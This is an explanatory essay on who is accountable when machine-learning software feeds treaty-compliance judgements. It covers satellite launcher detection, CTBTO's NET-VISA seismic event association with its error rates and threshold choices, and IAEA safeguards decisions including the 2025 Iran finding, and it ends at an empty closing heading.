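# Who answers for AI recommendations in arms control verification

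## How a treaty-compliance judgement is made and where AI enters

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and verification is the work of collecting evidence and judging from it whether a state complies. Governments and international bodies gather this evidence from satellites, seismometers, surveillance cameras, documents and, where a treaty allows them, inspectors. Software now processes much of this material before a person looks at it. Some of that software uses machine learning, which derives rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the worst case, one government accuses another of cheating on a nuclear treaty because a program misidentified a shadow. People in several organisations will have contributed to that accusation, and it is often unclear which of them has to answer for it.

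Using AI as a tool to verify nuclear treaties is a different subject from verifying treaties that would limit AI itself. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws on nuclear arms control to ask how states might check each other's compliance with rules on, for example, large AI training runs.

### From a satellite image to an accusation

Suppose two nuclear powers have signed a treaty that allows each of them 800 missile launchers, and each has given the other a list of its bases and the launchers at each one. Software at one side's monitoring agency examines a satellite image of a listed base and flags a long vehicle beside a shed. The vehicle looks like a mobile missile launcher. The software has counted ten launchers at the base, but the list gives nine.

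The satellite, which is the sensor here, supplies only a grid of brightness values or radar echoes. Problems can arise even at this stage, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists the manipulation of satellite imagery among the risks of using AI in this field.

The algorithm then compares the pixels with patterns from its training images and outputs a number, say 0.87 for "launcher". Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, stresses that a deep-learning program yields only probabilities (72% a person, 19% an animal, 9% a car, in Lueck's example) and that the programmer decides what happens to them. Somebody has therefore chosen the threshold above which the program raises an alert. An alert is a software output that marks an event, object or pattern as worth attention, but it is not yet a finding.

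An analyst then opens the image. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides an image analyst's work into establishing context, collecting imagery, analysing it and drawing conclusions. The alert helps mainly with the analysis. The analyst still has to check last month's images and find out whether the base is hosting an exercise. The tenth launcher might be a fuel truck, a decoy, or the fourth launcher counted again after it drove across the base between two images. The score of 0.87 also comes without reasons. Trajectory Magazine's *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (2019) noted that people have less confidence in an automated result when they do not understand the logic behind it or how far it generalises.

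If the analyst still sees a launcher, the case goes to a technical body, whose specialists compare the image with everything else they have, including the other side's declarations, intercepted signals and earlier doubts about the same base. They write an assessment and state how confident they are in it. An authorised decision-maker, who may be an official, a board or a whole government, reads the assessment and makes the compliance judgement, which is a conclusion about whether a state is keeping its treaty obligations.

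The last step is the response, which can be as mild as a private question to the other side's diplomats. Such a question takes little effort and may clear up a mistake before it does any harm. Lueck puts embargoes, sanctions and the threat of military force at the other end of the range.

Specialists use "monitoring" to mean collecting and analysing data on what a state is doing. Verification also includes ruling on whether the treaty allows it. In the example, nobody before the decision-maker in the chain has the authority to make that ruling.

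### Why a launcher is not yet a violation

Assume that the software was right and the vehicle is a launcher. Has the state broken the treaty?

The numbers in the example come from New START, which limited the strategic (long-range) nuclear arms of the United States and Russia until February 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers, whether deployed or not. These limits are national totals, so if the suspected state has declared 740 launchers, one more would not put it over the cap. The treaty may also require each side to report every launcher at every base, in which case an unreported launcher could breach that rule. But if the treaty allows a state several days to report a transfer and the launcher arrived last night, the state has not yet broken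 the rule.

A compliance judgement also depends on intent. A satellite image can look the same whether a clerk forgot to file a form or a general is hiding a reserve force, but a government would want to respond very differently in each case. With nuclear materials, the judgement depends almost entirely on intent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses measures called safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and these apply to plants that a state may lawfully run to make electricity. Lueck describes a program that distinguishes uranium mills from copper mills, which look very similar from above. Even a perfect version of that program could not determine whether the state had declared the mill or what it meant to do with the uranium.

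A detection can be correct and important without revealing a violation. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in 2021 in China, which for decades had only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. New START bound only the United States and Russia, so the silos broke none of its limits.

A compliance question can also arise with no object in any image. Satellites cannot see warheads, because they sit inside the missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone over New START's warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Both this "may" and the 0.87 in the example express doubt, but the score measures how well some pixels match a pattern, while the "may" reflects everything the assessors knew and did not know about an obligation. A program that looks only at images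 could not have reached that assessment.

States also decide how much the other side's sensors may show. Under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as Lueck recounts, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type of missile, but only at a resolution that kept the design secret. The Open Skies Treaty, which permits observation flights, limited aerial photographs to a resolution of 30 centimetres, although commercial satellites already matched or beat that. Whether to make machine learning an official verification tool is a similar political choice. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*, expects resistance from states without nuclear weapons. Many of them regard the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair because it lets five states keep such weapons, and AI surveillance would tighten the checks on everyone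 else.

### Developers, operators and decision-makers

Three parties share the work. The developer builds, trains or supplies the software, and may be a company, a laboratory or an in-house team. The operator is the agency whose analysts or inspectors run the software and review its alerts. The decision-maker makes the compliance judgement or acts on it. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when an intelligence agency writes its own image-recognition code.

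The choice of alert threshold shows how easily technical and political roles overlap. Kim points out that a system designed to catch every diversion of nuclear material will also raise false alarms, while one that flags only the most certain cases will miss some real ones. No setting avoids both. A developer can set the balance through a default value that nobody later reviews, although weighing the consequences of a false accusation against those of a missed weapons programme is a matter for governments. Kim calls the question of who decides such performance standards perplexing, which seems fair.

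If the tenth launcher was in fact a crane, and the government has already made its accusation in public, responsibility for that accusation can mean at least four things. Causal responsibility extends to everyone and everything that contributed to the accusation, from the developer's training images to the man who parked the crane. Moral responsibility falls on people who deserve blame because they knew or should have known better and could have acted otherwise. Legal responsibility is liability under some body of law, and the state alone may bear it even where a single employee made the mistake. Political responsibility comes with an office, so the minister who made the accusation has to stand by it or resign over it, even if someone else misread the image.

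Accountability differs from all four because it is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who is entitled to ask and can impose consequences. It exists before anything goes wrong, and it covers decisions that turn out to be right. A contractor's engineer whose carelessness caused an error may never face anyone entitled to question them, while a minister may have to explain to a parliament an error that no minister could have spotted. How much each party should have to answer for depends on what it knew and what it could control, and in this chain the parties with the knowledge are often not the ones with control.

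### What the software does so far

The main reason for using software is the volume of data. Lueck quotes a 2017 estimate by Robert Cardillo, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that analysing the next 20 years of commercial satellite imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. But the analysis of some kinds of evidence is much more automated than that of others.

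It is routine in nuclear-test monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but it already has an international network of some 300 sensor stations, and a data centre in Vienna processes their signals. Part of that processing is association, which means working out which signals across the stations came from the same event. Deployed software makes a first attempt, and analysts then correct it, because noise and false associations cause errors. The software in Lueck's 2019 account used conventional statistical processing, and machine learning was still being tested. Four groups had presented machine-learning prototypes in 2009, one each for seismic signals, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces, using ten years of labelled data for training. All four made the automatic results more accurate, but the researchers judged that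 the systems were not ready for operation.

Software is also used to sort open sources such as news reports, scientific papers and trade data. At the IAEA, its role is limited to sorting, and people and governments draw the conclusions.

Video review is at an earlier stage. Safeguards inspectors rely on surveillance cameras in nuclear plants, and someone has to review the footage. Kim describes a 2023 test by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Few real safeguards images are public, so the researchers generated artificial images of the containers that hold uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. They trained recognition models on these images and tested them on real photographs. They warned that such a model can learn features irrelevant to its task. For example, a model that has learned to identify containers by the floor of the storage hall could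 fail when the plant repaints the floor.

By 2019 companies were already selling programs that search satellite images for objects matching a sample picture, but Lueck found no evidence at that time that the IAEA used machine learning in its practical work on overhead images. Automated analysis is still only a proposal as an agreed method in a strategic arms treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests that AI-assisted radar and optical imagery could detect, classify and count nuclear bombers.

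Bombers on a known airfield are probably among the easier targets to detect. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), writing on disarmament without on-site access, list detecting undeclared uranium mines and weapons storage sites among the relevant tasks. With no list of sites to start from, the software would have to search a whole country, and each extra square kilometre adds another chance of a false alarm.

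Counting vehicles is also harder than recognising their type. In the Bochum Verification Project, researchers placed lines of acoustic and seismic sensors on the ground and classified passing military vehicles by their noise, with success rates between 69% and 98%. Lueck notes that telling vehicles of the same type apart may be difficult, because wear and repairs change the sound of an engine. Verifying a cap on launchers requires that ability, because otherwise the same launcher could be counted twice.

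### After New START

These weaknesses would matter less if inspectors were still visiting the bases. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arms, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never responded to a Russian offer to observe the treaty's central limits informally. Even if accepted, the offer would have kept the limits without verification.

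The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The two governments also traded data regularly and had a Bilateral Consultative Commission to settle disputes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". The visits ended well before the treaty did. The pandemic halted them in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused further disruption in 2022, and each side fell back largely on its own intelligence.

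The Federation of American Scientists proposes a replacement for New START that would keep the treaty's central limits and check them from space, an approach it calls "cooperative technical means". SALT II, a Cold War agreement, set a precedent by relying largely on national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring systems, such as satellites.

Diplomacy has produced little beyond proposals. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* considers whether all three countries might voluntarily observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which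 China would be unlikely to exceed even with a missile in every launcher. It adds that the arrangement could become unstable without a formal verification system.

Baker finds no known major failure in the system that verified New START, which combined satellites, data exchange and inspections. Baker's chief example of a weaker system that did fail is early nuclear safeguards, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, so this record does not prove that satellites alone would miss a launcher. But a limit without inspectors would leave a government fewer ways to check an alert. While New START inspections ran, a government with doubts about a tenth launcher could send people to the base or raise the matter in the Commission. Without inspectors, it could order another satellite pass, but the same software would probably sort that image too.

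## How an alert is produced and how often it is wrong: nuclear-test monitoring

Nuclear-test monitoring is more open about software errors than image recognition, where mistakes usually stay inside an intelligence agency. The International Data Centre in Vienna, run by the test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), keeps both the list of events its software produces and the version analysts have corrected. Its staff have published comparisons of the two.

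### From a shaking sensor to a list of events

The Centre draws on four kinds of station. Seismometers measure ground motion, hydrophones pick up sound in the sea, microbarometers detect sound too low-pitched for people to hear, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the planned total at 321 stations, 293 of which were certified by the end of 2025. Certified stations also stop sending data at times. In 2024 the main seismic network had an average data availability of 87.82%, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The software therefore has to work with gaps in the network that change over time.

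Detection happens at each seismic station separately. The software averages the strength of the signal over a short recent window and over a much longer one, and divides:

ratio = short-term average / long-term average

When the ratio passes a preset value, the software records a detection. An explosion 5,000 kilometres away or a lorry driving past the station can push the ratio over that value. The software then measures the wave's arrival time, the direction it came from, and its slowness. Slowness describes how quickly the wave crossed the station's sensors and helps indicate how far away the source is.

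Next the software groups the detections into events. It does this three times for each stretch of data. After one hour it issues the first Standard Event List, SEL1, using data from the primary seismic stations and the hydrophones. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* provides for another 120 seismic stations, the auxiliary network, which send data when the Centre requests them. The software uses the events on SEL1 to decide which auxiliary data to request. It adds these data and low-frequency sound recordings to produce SEL2 after four hours, and it issues SEL3 after six. If the software misses a small event in SEL1, it may never request the nearby auxiliary data that would have revealed the event.

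States can look at all three lists, including SEL1, before any analyst has checked the alerts on them. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes the automatic lists as the first of the Centre's products that would indicate a suspicious explosion.

The analysts start from SEL3. They correct arrival times, add detections the software missed and delete events it built from unrelated noise. Much of the work is regrouping signals, because the software may split the signals of one large earthquake into several events or combine the signals of two aftershocks into one. They then look for events the software missed altogether, using tools that show when a wave from a given place should have reached each station.

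Every event the analysts save goes into the Late Event Bulletin. Events that enough stations recorded also go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which is due about 48 hours after the event and is the Centre's main product for seismic and acoustic signals. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, count 1,019,870 events in the late bulletin from 2000 to 2024 and 815,005 in the reviewed one. About one in five saved events therefore did not meet the reviewed bulletin's stricter standard, although an analyst had judged them to be real. The Centre could lower the standard, but smaller events are much more numerous, and analysts would have to review all of them.

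### Two ways to build an event

Since 2001 the Centre has used a program called Global Association for the association step, with only minor changes. The program divides the Earth's surface into grid cells and works out, for each cell, which recorded detections would fit an event there. This produces many hypothetical events, which overlap because one detection can fit several cells. The program then chooses among them using seismological rules, which have many settings that are slow and difficult to tune.

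Global Association also ignores stations that detected nothing, as *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains. Suppose five distant stations report faint signals that fit an event in central Australia, but a sensitive station 300 kilometres from the spot recorded nothing. An analyst would doubt the event at once, but the program leaves the silent station out of its calculation.

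NET-VISA, the newer program, grew out of the 2009 effort to interest machine-learning researchers in the Centre's data. It is a Bayesian program: it starts from a model of how events cause detections, then searches for the set of events that best explains the recorded detections. It uses much the same physics of wave travel as Global Association, but it also models how likely each station is to detect a given event, so a missing detection counts as evidence too. It also explicitly accounts for the chance that a detection is noise.

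NET-VISA builds events by repeating a few moves:

1. It takes detections as possible first arrivals from a source and proposes an event that could have caused them.
2. It assigns detections to events, and reassigns them when another event explains them better.
3. It tries 100 random adjustments to an event's place, depth, time and magnitude, within set limits, and keeps the best.
4. It discards events with too low a score.

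The score compares two explanations of the same detections:

score = P(the event happened and caused them) / P(no such event happened, and they are noise or the tail of another signal)

NET-VISA deletes an event whose score is below one, which means that noise is the better explanation.

NET-VISA learns most of its probabilities from past events. It compares events in the Late Event Bulletin with the signals that each station recorded, and learns how far a station's readings tend to differ from the theory. These learned expectations are its priors. Originally, the program recalculated many of them every week from the latest 60 days of the bulletin. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that experts worried an error in one of these weekly updates could disrupt operations, so they built a version with long-term priors,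 which learns from about ten years of data. Stability is the better argument for the change, because the gain in detection was small. In a test on events from 13 May to 8 July, the share of analysts' events that the program also found rose from 0.770 to 0.780.

If analysts start from NET-VISA's events, the bulletin they save will partly reflect which events the program showed them, and the program will later learn from that bulletin. Using ten years of data reduces this effect, especially while most of those years date from when analysts started from Global Association's events, but does not remove it.

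A second worry is that NET-VISA could dismiss a secret test as implausible if a state held it somewhere without earthquakes, because the program's model includes a map of where earthquakes usually happen. To prevent this, the developers gave every point on Earth some probability of an event. They also checked North Korea's third test, in 2013. Its location score was −12.7, but the evidence from the stations far outweighed this, and the overall event score was 821.5. The map would matter more for a much smaller explosion with only a few faint detections.

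### How often the lists are wrong

From July 2018 to July 2019 the Centre ran both programs on the same detections and compared their output with the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events that the program found | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| Reviewed events that it missed | 30.25% | 13.64% |
| Events on its own list with no match in the reviewed bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |

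More than half of the events each program listed did not appear in the reviewed bulletin. Not all of these were false, because the reviewed bulletin leaves out events that analysts saved but too few stations recorded. The true share of phantom events must therefore be lower, but these figures do not show by how much. NET-VISA's advantage is mainly that it misses fewer events. It cut the share of missed events by more than half, but barely changed the share of listed events that had no match in the bulletin.

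Analysts catch many of the missed events by scanning. At a CTBTO conference in September 2025, Ali and Alamneh reported that scanning adds roughly 17 to 21% of events. Most of these had magnitudes below 4.0 and were defined by fewer than eight signal arrivals. A cheating state would try to hide a test among small events like these. North Korea's first test, in 2006, had a magnitude of 4.1, just above the range in which the software most often fails. Global Association did detect that test, from 13 defining arrivals, as well as the five later North Korean tests.

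Before NET-VISA went into service, two analysts tested it on several days of old data. In one trial, they reviewed the events it proposed adding to three days of the finished Late Event Bulletin. They accepted 42 of 116 proposals, or 36%, but only six met the stricter standard for the reviewed bulletin. In another trial, covering five days, they first removed the events that earlier scanning had found, to see whether NET-VISA would recover them. They accepted 75 of 177 proposals, and 33 of those 75 met the stricter standard. The program found real events that people had overlooked, but across both trials the analysts rejected about three proposals for every two they accepted.

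The Centre made NET-VISA available to all its analysts in January 2018 as an extra scanner. After reviewing SEL3, an analyst could press a button and see what else NET-VISA had found. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues measured the effect in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* by comparing three periods of 1,200 days between 2012 and 2021, two before the change and one after. The number of events in the Late Event Bulletin rose by about 4.6%, with an average of seven events a day, and the number from scanning rose by 17.9%.

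A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as new stations or more seismic activity. But Ali and colleagues report that the number of events on SEL3 fell slightly from 2018 to 2021, which they attribute to lower seismicity, while the analysts' bulletins did not shrink. That makes NET-VISA the most likely explanation for the gain. The 4.6% gain is much smaller than the gap between the two programs in the table might suggest, because the analysts had already been finding many of the missing events by hand.

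These figures all treat the analysts' bulletin as correct, but analysts miss events too. For 2013, the Centre also checked the results against events that seismologists elsewhere had confirmed and located to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found more of these events than either Global Association or the analysts did. Some appeared only on NET-VISA's list, and eight appeared only in the analysts' bulletin. An event that analysts delete from NET-VISA's list may therefore be real.

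A worldwide average can also hide large local differences. In one stretch of the eastern Mediterranean, NET-VISA built 3,188 events in a period for which Global Association built 1,478, a ratio of 2.16 compared with 1.16 worldwide. One auxiliary station on Crete supplied 5,050 associations to NET-VISA's events there and 331 to Global Association's. The developers thought NET-VISA's greater use of auxiliary stations was the most likely reason, but they had not studied the region closely enough to be sure. A government that received an alert from this area would want the local error rate, because a global figure could mislead it badly.

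Both programs work from detections, so neither can recover information that the detection step discarded. SIGVISA, a research program, uses the waveforms themselves. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found many additional small events at the same precision as existing systems and cut the average location error by a factor of four. It does better partly because explosions at the same site produce similar traces, as five events at the North Korean test site did. That similarity would not help with the first test at a new site, because there would be no earlier trace to compare it with.

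### An approved replacement

NET-VISA has mostly been used as an additional scanner, but its status is changing. In 2025 CTBTO's Working Group B, the body in which member states deal with verification, approved the latest version, which uses long-term priors, as the starting point for analysts' work. The group's waveform experts had reviewed six presentations on a plan to swap the two programs. Authorised users in member states are to have access to the resulting list. CTBTO includes the approval in its highlights of the year but does not say there that the switch is complete.

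In September 2025, Ali and Alamneh still listed NET-VISA as a button among the scanning tools and recommended integrating it into the automatic process. The cautious reading is that NET-VISA has been approved to become the main method, and that its published operational record comes from its use as a scanning tool.

An extra scanner can only add to what analysts have already reviewed, whereas a starting point determines what they look at first. That matters if they tend to accept what the screen shows them. The table gives good reason to expect a better list from NET-VISA, but it does not show how analysts will behave when they start from that list.

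### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The Reviewed Event Bulletin would consist almost entirely of earthquakes even if it contained no errors. Of the 815,005 events it listed from 2000 to 2024, six were known nuclear tests, all North Korean, or about one event in 136,000. The Centre's software therefore also screens events for signs of a natural origin. For instance, an event 100 kilometres down cannot be a bomb, because nobody can drill that deep. Explosions also usually produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size.

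When violations are this rare, a program can be right about almost every case and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is true. With V for a real violation and A for an alert, it reads:

P(V | A) = P(A | V) × P(V) / [P(A | V) × P(V) + P(A | not V) × P(not V)]

P(V) is the base rate, the share of all cases that are real violations. P(A | V) is the detection rate, and P(A | not V) is the false-alarm rate.

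A hypothetical monitoring program examines 10,000 cases, of which five are real violations. It detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent cases. On average, it flags 4.75 of the five violations and about 100 of the 9,995 innocent cases. The agency therefore gets about 105 alerts, and the chance that a given alert is real is about 4.5%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that the system flags 1% of innocent cases, not that 1% of its alerts are wrong. People regularly confuse the two, so a minister told of the 1% rate may conclude that an alert is 99% certain. If violations were ten times rarer, the same program with the same error rates would be right in fewer than one alert in 200.

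Moving the threshold changes the mix. The rates in the strict and loose rows are also invented, but the trade-off they show is general.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts | Real violations missed | Chance that an alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | about 14 | 1 | 29% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | about 105 | 0.25 | 4.5% |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | about 505 | 0.05 | 1% |

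The strict setting gives the agency a short list that it can investigate thoroughly, but on average it misses one violator in five. The loose setting catches practically every violator but also produces 500 false alarms, which make the real violators hard to find. Better software can improve the results in every row of the table, but it cannot decide which row the agency should use.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose the agency puts its 105 alerts through another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. About 4.5 real violations and one false alarm would pass, and the chance that a remaining alert is true would rise to 82%. Having a second person look at the same seismogram helps much less, because whatever caused the software's error may also mislead the person.

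Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground is the most useful independent evidence of an underground nuclear test because it can distinguish a nuclear bomb from a very large pile of conventional explosives. Seismic waves can show only that something exploded. However, the air already contains some radioactive xenon from human activity, and the level varies widely. The CTBTO has three transportable detectors in Japan to study this background. At the end of 2025, 26 of the 40 planned noble-gas systems were certified. An explosion deep in rock that contains gas well may also leak too little xenon to detect, so finding none does not rule out a nuclear test.

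### Who owns the threshold

The Centre's chain contains several thresholds. A signal has to exceed the background by some ratio, an event needs a minimum score, and the reviewed bulletin requires a certain amount of station evidence. For NET-VISA, Shashkin and colleagues describe an error measure that gives a missed event about ten times the weight of a false one. They reason that missing a real event can do far more harm than including a few uncertain ones. NET-VISA's developers had earlier used the same ratio to choose the 60-day learning period.

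A little algebra shows what such a ratio means. Let p be the chance that a case is real, M the cost of missing a real one, and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alert is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is justified once the case has a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being real. This threshold rises to 50% if the two are equally bad, and to about 91% if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss.

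A ten-to-one ratio looks sensible for the Centre's lists, because a false entry takes an analyst some time to check and a missed event may be a nuclear test. It would be reckless as a standard for public accusations. A government that accused another state whenever the chance of a violation passed 9% would be wrong in most of the cases near that threshold. Yet a ministry can adopt the same threshold without noticing, if it treats the entries in an early automatic list as suspicious events. Engineers designed that threshold for sorting an analyst's workload.

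So each threshold needs an owner, a named official or body that sets the balance between misses and false alarms, records its reasons and answers questions about them. Diplomats and ministers can do this without understanding detection curves, because engineers can give them a table like the one above, with real rates in it, and they can choose a row. Publishing a threshold would help a cheat work out how small a test must be to avoid detection, but states could keep the exact value confidential and still record who chose it.

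CTBTO already provides some accountability. Its experts proposed the change to NET-VISA and a body of member states accepted it, so a state that dislikes the new starting point knows where to complain. Most users of such software can't offer that much. But when a working group approves a whole list of events, it takes only weak responsibility for the choices within it. The public explanation of the ten-to-one weight, for example, is on a software engineering poster with a notice that the views are the authors' own.

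In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The seismometers of the time often could not distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious events. It had once asked for twenty inspections a year but came down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered up to three. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspectors would work, and they resolved neither dispute. In August, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

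An inspection quota acts as a threshold because it limits how many alerts a state may follow up. If earthquakes produce 69 suspicious signals in a year and a secret test produces one more, three visits to randomly chosen sites have a 4% chance of including the test site, and seven have a 10% chance. Good seismologists would do better than chance and could calculate by how much. But seismic data could not show whether a given chance of exposure would deter the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who feared that inspectors would spy, or satisfy the US Senate, whose consent President John F. Kennedy needed. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to settle that themselves, and everyone knew which leader was behind each number.

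The Senate faced the question again in 1999, when it voted against ratifying the present treaty. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* notes that inadequate existing monitoring systems were one factor in that decision. How much monitoring is adequate again depends partly on technical questions and partly on how much risk a senator will accept.

### The final judgement stays with states

The 1996 treaty has no annual quota, and it leaves any accusation to the states. Part I of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* requires the Centre to process the stations' data routinely, using automatic methods and human analysis, and to provide the results to all parties. Under the same provisions, these results do not prejudge the nature of any event, and the final judgement remains the responsibility of the states. The Centre can report that an event of magnitude 4.1 happened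 at a certain time and place, and even that it does not look like an earthquake, but a government has to decide whether it was a nuclear test.

This divides responsibility unusually clearly between the Centre, which answers for the quality of its data and lists, and each state, which answers for what it concludes from them. The arrangement also protects the Centre, whose staff would find it hard to keep stations running in countries they had accused. The drawback is that no single body has to reach a conclusion. If 20 governments read the same bulletin and only three call the event a test, the treaty's technical staff have no authority to say who is right.

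Governments also differ in their ability to judge an event. Some run their own seismic networks and satellites, while others have nobody who can read a seismogram. In 2022 CTBTO launched an initiative to give every member state a working National Data Centre, the domestic office that receives and analyses the network's data, and 17 states have since established or revived one. A state can also ask the International Data Centre for expert technical analysis, a deeper study of a particular event. The International Data Centre is still preparing software for this service that would compare the event's waveforms with those of earlier events. In practice, a state without its own experts will rely on the International Data Centre's lists or on an ally's judgement, although it remains formally responsible for the result.

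The treaty's strongest means of settling a doubt is an on-site inspection. According to CTBTO, the sole purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that might help identify the violator. A state would have to request the inspection, and the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it, with penalties possible for abusive requests. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that a full-scale rehearsal in Namibia, the first since 2014, would need about 150 tonnes of equipment.

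None of this is available for a real event, because the treaty is not in force. By August 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, but all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it before it takes effect, and only 35 of them had. The missing nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations send their data and the analysts correct the lists much as they would if the treaty were in force. But a government that suspects a test, as the United States did after a seismic event in the Kara Sea in 1997, cannot request an international inspection and has to judge the event from a distance.

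## Nuclear safeguards: software sorts, people and governments conclude

The test-ban treaty leaves any accusation to individual governments, but the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can formally judge a state. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Within two weeks, critics were claiming that the allegation against Iran had come from a computer program.

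### From an inspector's swab to a vote

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Agency uses what a state declares, what its own staff collect in the field, and any other relevant information. Fieldwork is still a large part of the job. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 checked seals for 2025. An issue of the IAEA Bulletin on safeguards lists around 870 staff in the department, including about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to nuclear sites.

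Suppose an inspector wipes a workshop wall with a cloth and a laboratory finds particles of processed uranium on the cloth, although the state never declared any uranium at the workshop. The inspector can conclude that uranium was there and that the declaration left it out, but not that anyone was building a bomb, because the particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment.

The result goes to a state evaluation group, a team of inspectors and analysts who follow one country. They compare it with the state's declarations, satellite images and open sources. If these don't agree, the Agency asks the state to explain, and the exchange can last for years. The Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, uses the groups' work to draw conclusions about each state every year. When serious questions remain unresolved, the Director General takes them to the Board.

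The Agency's Statute, its founding treaty, governs the last steps. Under Article XII.C, inspectors determine whether a state complies and report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance it finds, and reports the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Under the Statute, then, both the inspectors and the Board judge compliance. Alvira (2026) explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that, in practice, the Secretariat supplies a technical assessment and the Board decides whether it amounts to non-compliance.

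Most states without nuclear weapons have an agreement with the Agency that follows a standard text from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand urgent action from a state when verification depends on it, even during a formal dispute between the state and the Agency. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, it may report the state under Article XII.C, even if nobody has shown that any material is missing. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have given and allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

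This rule makes sense, because a state could otherwise protect itself by locking the inspectors out. It also means that a mistaken alert can do harm without anyone confirming it. If software wrongly flags a site and the state refuses to discuss it, the open question adds to what the Agency cannot verify, and the refusal is a real problem even though the alert was false.

Alvira notes that neither the Board nor the General Conference, in which all member states sit, has tried to define non-compliance, presumably to leave room for unusual cases. A finding of non-compliance is a serious sign that a state has not met its obligations, but it does not confirm a secret weapons programme.

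The Iranian case went through all these stages. For years, the Agency had asked Iran to explain nuclear material and equipment at undeclared sites, which came from activities that ran until the early 2000s. On 31 May 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi sent the Board a long report on the open questions. The United States, Britain, France and Germany then drafted a resolution. According to diplomats cited in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 states voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote because they had not paid enough of their contributions.

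The resolution called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance urgently. It also stated that the Agency's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. The Board did not refer the case to the Council that day. After its previous finding against Iran, in September 2005, it had waited until February 2006 to do so.

Grossi answers to the Board for the accuracy of his report. The 19 governments each answer to their own parliament or public for the finding, and they had political as well as technical reasons for their votes. A government that voted yes because it relied on a report that turned out to be wrong could blame Grossi for the facts, but it would still be responsible for deciding that those facts amounted to non-compliance.

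### What the software sorts

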